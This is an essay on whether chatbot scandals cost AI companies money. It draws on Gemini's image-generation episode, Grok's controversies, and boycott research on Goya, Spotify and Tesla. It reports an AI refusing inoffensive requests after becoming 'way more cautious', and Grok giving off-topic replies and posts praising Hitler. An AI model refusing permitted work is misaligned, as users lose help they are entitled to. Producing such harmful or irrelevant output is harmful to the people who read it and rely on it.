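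Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, admitted that the feature had "missed the mark" in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he said Google had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He also said the model had become "way more cautious" over time and refused inoffensive requests. Google had presumably been trying to avoid the embarrassment of earlier image generators, which showed hardly anyone but white people.

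The comparison must then also include *q*, the chance that an over-cautious response causes a scandal, and *T*, the cost of that scandal. A developer should refuse only if *p* × *S* is greater than *r* + *q* × *T*. Suppose one risky answer in 50 million causes a $10 million scandal, an expected cost of 20 cents an answer. If a refusal loses only 10 cents of goodwill, the developer should refuse. But if one refusal in 50 million also causes a $10 million scandal, refusing costs 30 cents and the developer should answer.

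For most companies *T* is probably modest. Gemini's share of the chatbot market grew strongly in 2025, so the episode did Google no obvious lasting damage. *T* should be much larger for xAI, because a prim refusal contradicts its advertising and its owner mocks such behaviour in public. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). When Grok gives an answer he considers "woke", he complains and promises a correction.

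The two companies also reacted in opposite directions. After a scandal about excessive caution, Google refused to generate any pictures of people, at least for a while, while xAI responded to Musk's complaints in July 2025 by telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

### An owner who can ignore the bill

At most large companies, shareholders can replace a chief executive who keeps losing customers, so the chief executive has a personal reason to avoid scandals. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, and its AI unit no longer depends much on advertisers.

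This kind of control lets the owner accept the financial loss from a scandal, though it doesn't reduce that loss. He may think it worth bearing because he wants political influence, believes in the product, or enjoys the fight. These benefits don't appear in the company's accounts, so an outsider could correctly calculate that a scandal had been expensive and still fail to predict what the owner would do.

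Tesla's shareholders can't easily make Musk change course, even when they are unhappy. In early 2025, when he was running President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, investors pleaded with him to step back and attend to the struggling car company (Fortune, 2025). SpaceX's public shareholders have even less power over him.

Family ownership can offer similar protection. Goya Foods, an American company that sells Latin American groceries, faced a political boycott in 2020. Because Goya was private and family-owned, its chief executive could say what he liked without answering to outside shareholders or a board, as Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) points out.

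### What boycotts and buycotts do to sales

Many Latino leaders called for a boycott of Goya in July 2020 after its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised Trump at the White House. Trump's supporters called for a "buycott", which is buying a company's products to support it when others condemn it. Media outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

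*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used the shopping records of 33,486 households and found that Goya's sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. Over the first two weeks, 16.9% of Goya's buyers were buying it for the first time. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, didn't buy less.

The whole increase in sales disappeared within three weeks. The new buyers from Republican areas didn't keep buying, while a modest boycott in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily.

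The Goya result supports the argument about late entrants. Kellogg Insight notes that only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could therefore boycott it, whereas any shopper could join the buycott. But the Goya result also exposes a weakness in the invented example, which assumed that new customers would stay for a year. If they leave after three weeks, they bring in about $1.7 million instead of $30 million, and the irreverent company loses money on its scandal even without a legal bill. For the company to break even, they would have to stay for four months, assuming that the customers it lost stay away all year. Grok's rush of downloads in January 2026 had faded by April.

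Spotify is a closer comparison to a chatbot than Goya is, since people subscribe to it. In January 2022 Neil Young and other musicians left Spotify over false claims about COVID-19 on Joe Rogan's podcast, and calls for a boycott spread on Twitter. *Rejoinder* (2023), by the researchers who had studied Goya, used card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans and found no measurable effect on the number of paying subscribers or on revenue in the eight weeks that followed. It suggests that personal playlists make leaving a nuisance. The data didn't cover people who use Spotify free, who could have reacted more strongly.

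Musk's own car company, Tesla, fared much worse. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared new vehicle registrations in more Democratic and more Republican counties between March 2020 and April 2025. Tesla's sales had been growing faster in Democratic counties until Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, after which the trend reversed.

Tesla's lost sales were estimated in two ways. One method extends the earlier sales trend and attributes the shortfall to Musk. The other compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, to remove changes that affected all such cars. The methods give losses of 1.02 million and 1.26 million cars, or 67% and 83% of the number Tesla actually sold. Nearly every buyer who avoided Tesla seems to have bought another electric or hybrid car instead.

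Musk didn't gain Republican buyers to make up for this. In NBC polls, the share of Republicans with a positive view of him rose from 30% in August 2021 to 75% in March 2025, but Tesla's sales in heavily Republican counties didn't increase beyond their earlier trend.

The size of the estimate is open to doubt, though even half the estimated loss would be very large. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its main figures assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers. Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). They had some reason to be, because the estimate implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold about two and a half times as many cars in early 2025, despite its ageing range. If rivals also released models after 2022 that appealed especially to Democrats, the method would wrongly attribute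 some of those sales to Musk's politics.

Some evidence also comes from chatbots. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its contract. Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and on 28 February US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Claude soon overtook ChatGPT in US downloads. But Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had accepted similar limits from OpenAI, so many users were probably reacting to what each company seemed to stand for.

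These figures cover only a few days, and deleting an app isn't the same as cancelling a subscription. But they suggest that chatbot users can switch quickly, and that a company known for caution can benefit from a buycott during a controversy, as an irreverent one can.

| Product | Cost of trying or leaving | Visible to others | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goya food | Low | Hardly | Sales up 22%, gone within three weeks |
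| Bud Light | Low | Often | Sales down 28% over three months |
| Spotify | Low to try, higher to leave | Hardly | No measurable change in subscribers |
| Tesla cars | High | Yes | Sales an estimated 40% to 45% below what they would have been |
| ChatGPT | Low | Hardly | App removals up 295% in a day |

Grok is most like Goya because it costs little to try, and somewhat like Spotify once a person has paid for a subscription. It is least like a car, which is expensive and lets other people see its owner's taste. Grok use is similarly visible only through the @grok account, which people use in public.

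In the cases in the table, people objected to a chief executive, a podcast, an advertisement or a contract, not to the product itself. Grok's scandals came from its own output. A customer who doesn't care about Musk's politics may still doubt a chatbot that answers questions about baseball by talking about South Africa. The research on boycotts therefore probably understates how much such faults cost a company.

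### Objections to the argument

In 2025, xAI promised new checks after Grok's "white genocide" replies and apologised for the "MechaHitler" posts. This suggests that the scandals weren't profitable, because a company profiting from outrage would surely have let it continue.

This shows that not every scandal is good for an irreverent brand, but the company may still gain from jokes that annoy its critics. It may lose from replies that are useless or praise Hitler, so it has every reason to stop them quickly. An apology can also help with other audiences, such as the Pentagon, while doing little harm to the company's standing with subscribers.

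Even so, apologising is riskier for a divisive brand than for an ordinary one. When Bud Light was boycotted, people on the other side didn't rally to buy it. *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (Axios, 2023) attributes this to a conciliatory statement by the chief executive of its American parent company. Supporters are unlikely to rally to a company that won't defend itself. Some of Grok's fans demanded MechaHitler back, but there is no sign that xAI lost many fans by apologising.

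Business customers are a harder problem. A bank that wants a chatbot for its customers needs it to be reliable, and hardly any bank will sign up because a chatbot has upset people. Suppose the irreverent company's individual customers react as in the example, for a net gain of 2%, while its business customers react like the mainstream company's customers, for a net loss of 4.5%. The company then loses money from the scandal if businesses provide more than about 31% of its revenue.

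xAI can partly avoid this by selling businesses a plainer product, such as the version of Grok without its editorial instructions. But a buyer has to trust the supplier as well as the model. This objection largely succeeds, since irreverence can win subscribers and still keep xAI out of much of the business market.

The remaining objection is that a general-purpose chatbot needs customers who dislike its owner's politics. Gillingham and colleagues open their paper with Michael Jordan's explanation for not endorsing a Democrat, "Republicans buy sneakers, too," and the same reasoning applies to Democrats who use chatbots for recipes and spreadsheets.

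The cost model misses this problem because it includes only people who leave. If, for example, 40% of chatbot users would never use one with Grok's reputation, xAI has given up that share of the market before any scandal happens. Grok's losses from each scandal still look small because those people were never users who could leave.

A late entrant can argue that it would never have won most of the people its brand offends. With ChatGPT far ahead, a company may do better as the first choice of a minority than as everyone's fourth choice. That was a good argument when Grok had about 2% of the American market, but it becomes less convincing as xAI tries to grow beyond 18%. Tesla's experience also suggests that customers offended by a company's owner may leave long before he attracts others to replace them.

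### Strategy, indifference or loss of control

Even if xAI stands to lose little from a scandal, that doesn't prove anyone there made that calculation. The three readings of the company's conduct differ on how its leaders expect a scandal to affect them and what they do about it.

If provocation is a strategy, xAI's leaders expect to gain from scandals and act to make them more likely. Outrages should then cluster around product launches and subscription offers, and stay within what customers enjoy and the law allows. xAI would loosen its safeguards after an episode that brought in users. There would be some evidence of this calculation inside the company, such as staff counting new subscribers after each uproar. A strategist would be unlikely to pick a scandal that made the product useless or overshadowed the launch of a new model.

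If xAI's leaders are indifferent to scandal, they expect to lose little from one and won't do much to prevent it. Scandals would follow no particular timing. Warnings from staff would go unanswered, and the company would put off known, cheap repairs until somebody outside made delay more damaging. It would fix faults that irritated paying users faster than faults that hurt strangers. Fines and bans would change its behaviour, but perhaps only in the countries that imposed them.

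A company that has lost control expects scandals to hurt it and tries to prevent them, but fails. Its errors should show no consistent bias, and some should embarrass or contradict Musk. It should also be spending heavily on testing and monitoring between scandals, and the same kind of fault should become rarer as it gains staff and experience. Larger fines would achieve little because such a company already wants to prevent scandals but lacks the competence to do so. An outside auditor would help it more.

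Some of the most quoted evidence is consistent with a plan, with indifference and with an embarrassing mistake. Musk's jokes fit all three, and any company might delete the posts and apologise once a scandal had become too large, whatever it had wanted beforehand. How xAI acts in the quiet months between scandals is more informative, because prevention then costs money and brings no publicity.

The answer may also differ between products. A company can deliberately sell sexual images, neglect to monitor what users do with them, and break its reply bot by accident. The answer can also change over time. A company that loses few customers after its first accident has less reason to spend money on preventing the next one, so it can go from losing control of its product to being indifferent about it without anyone deciding to.
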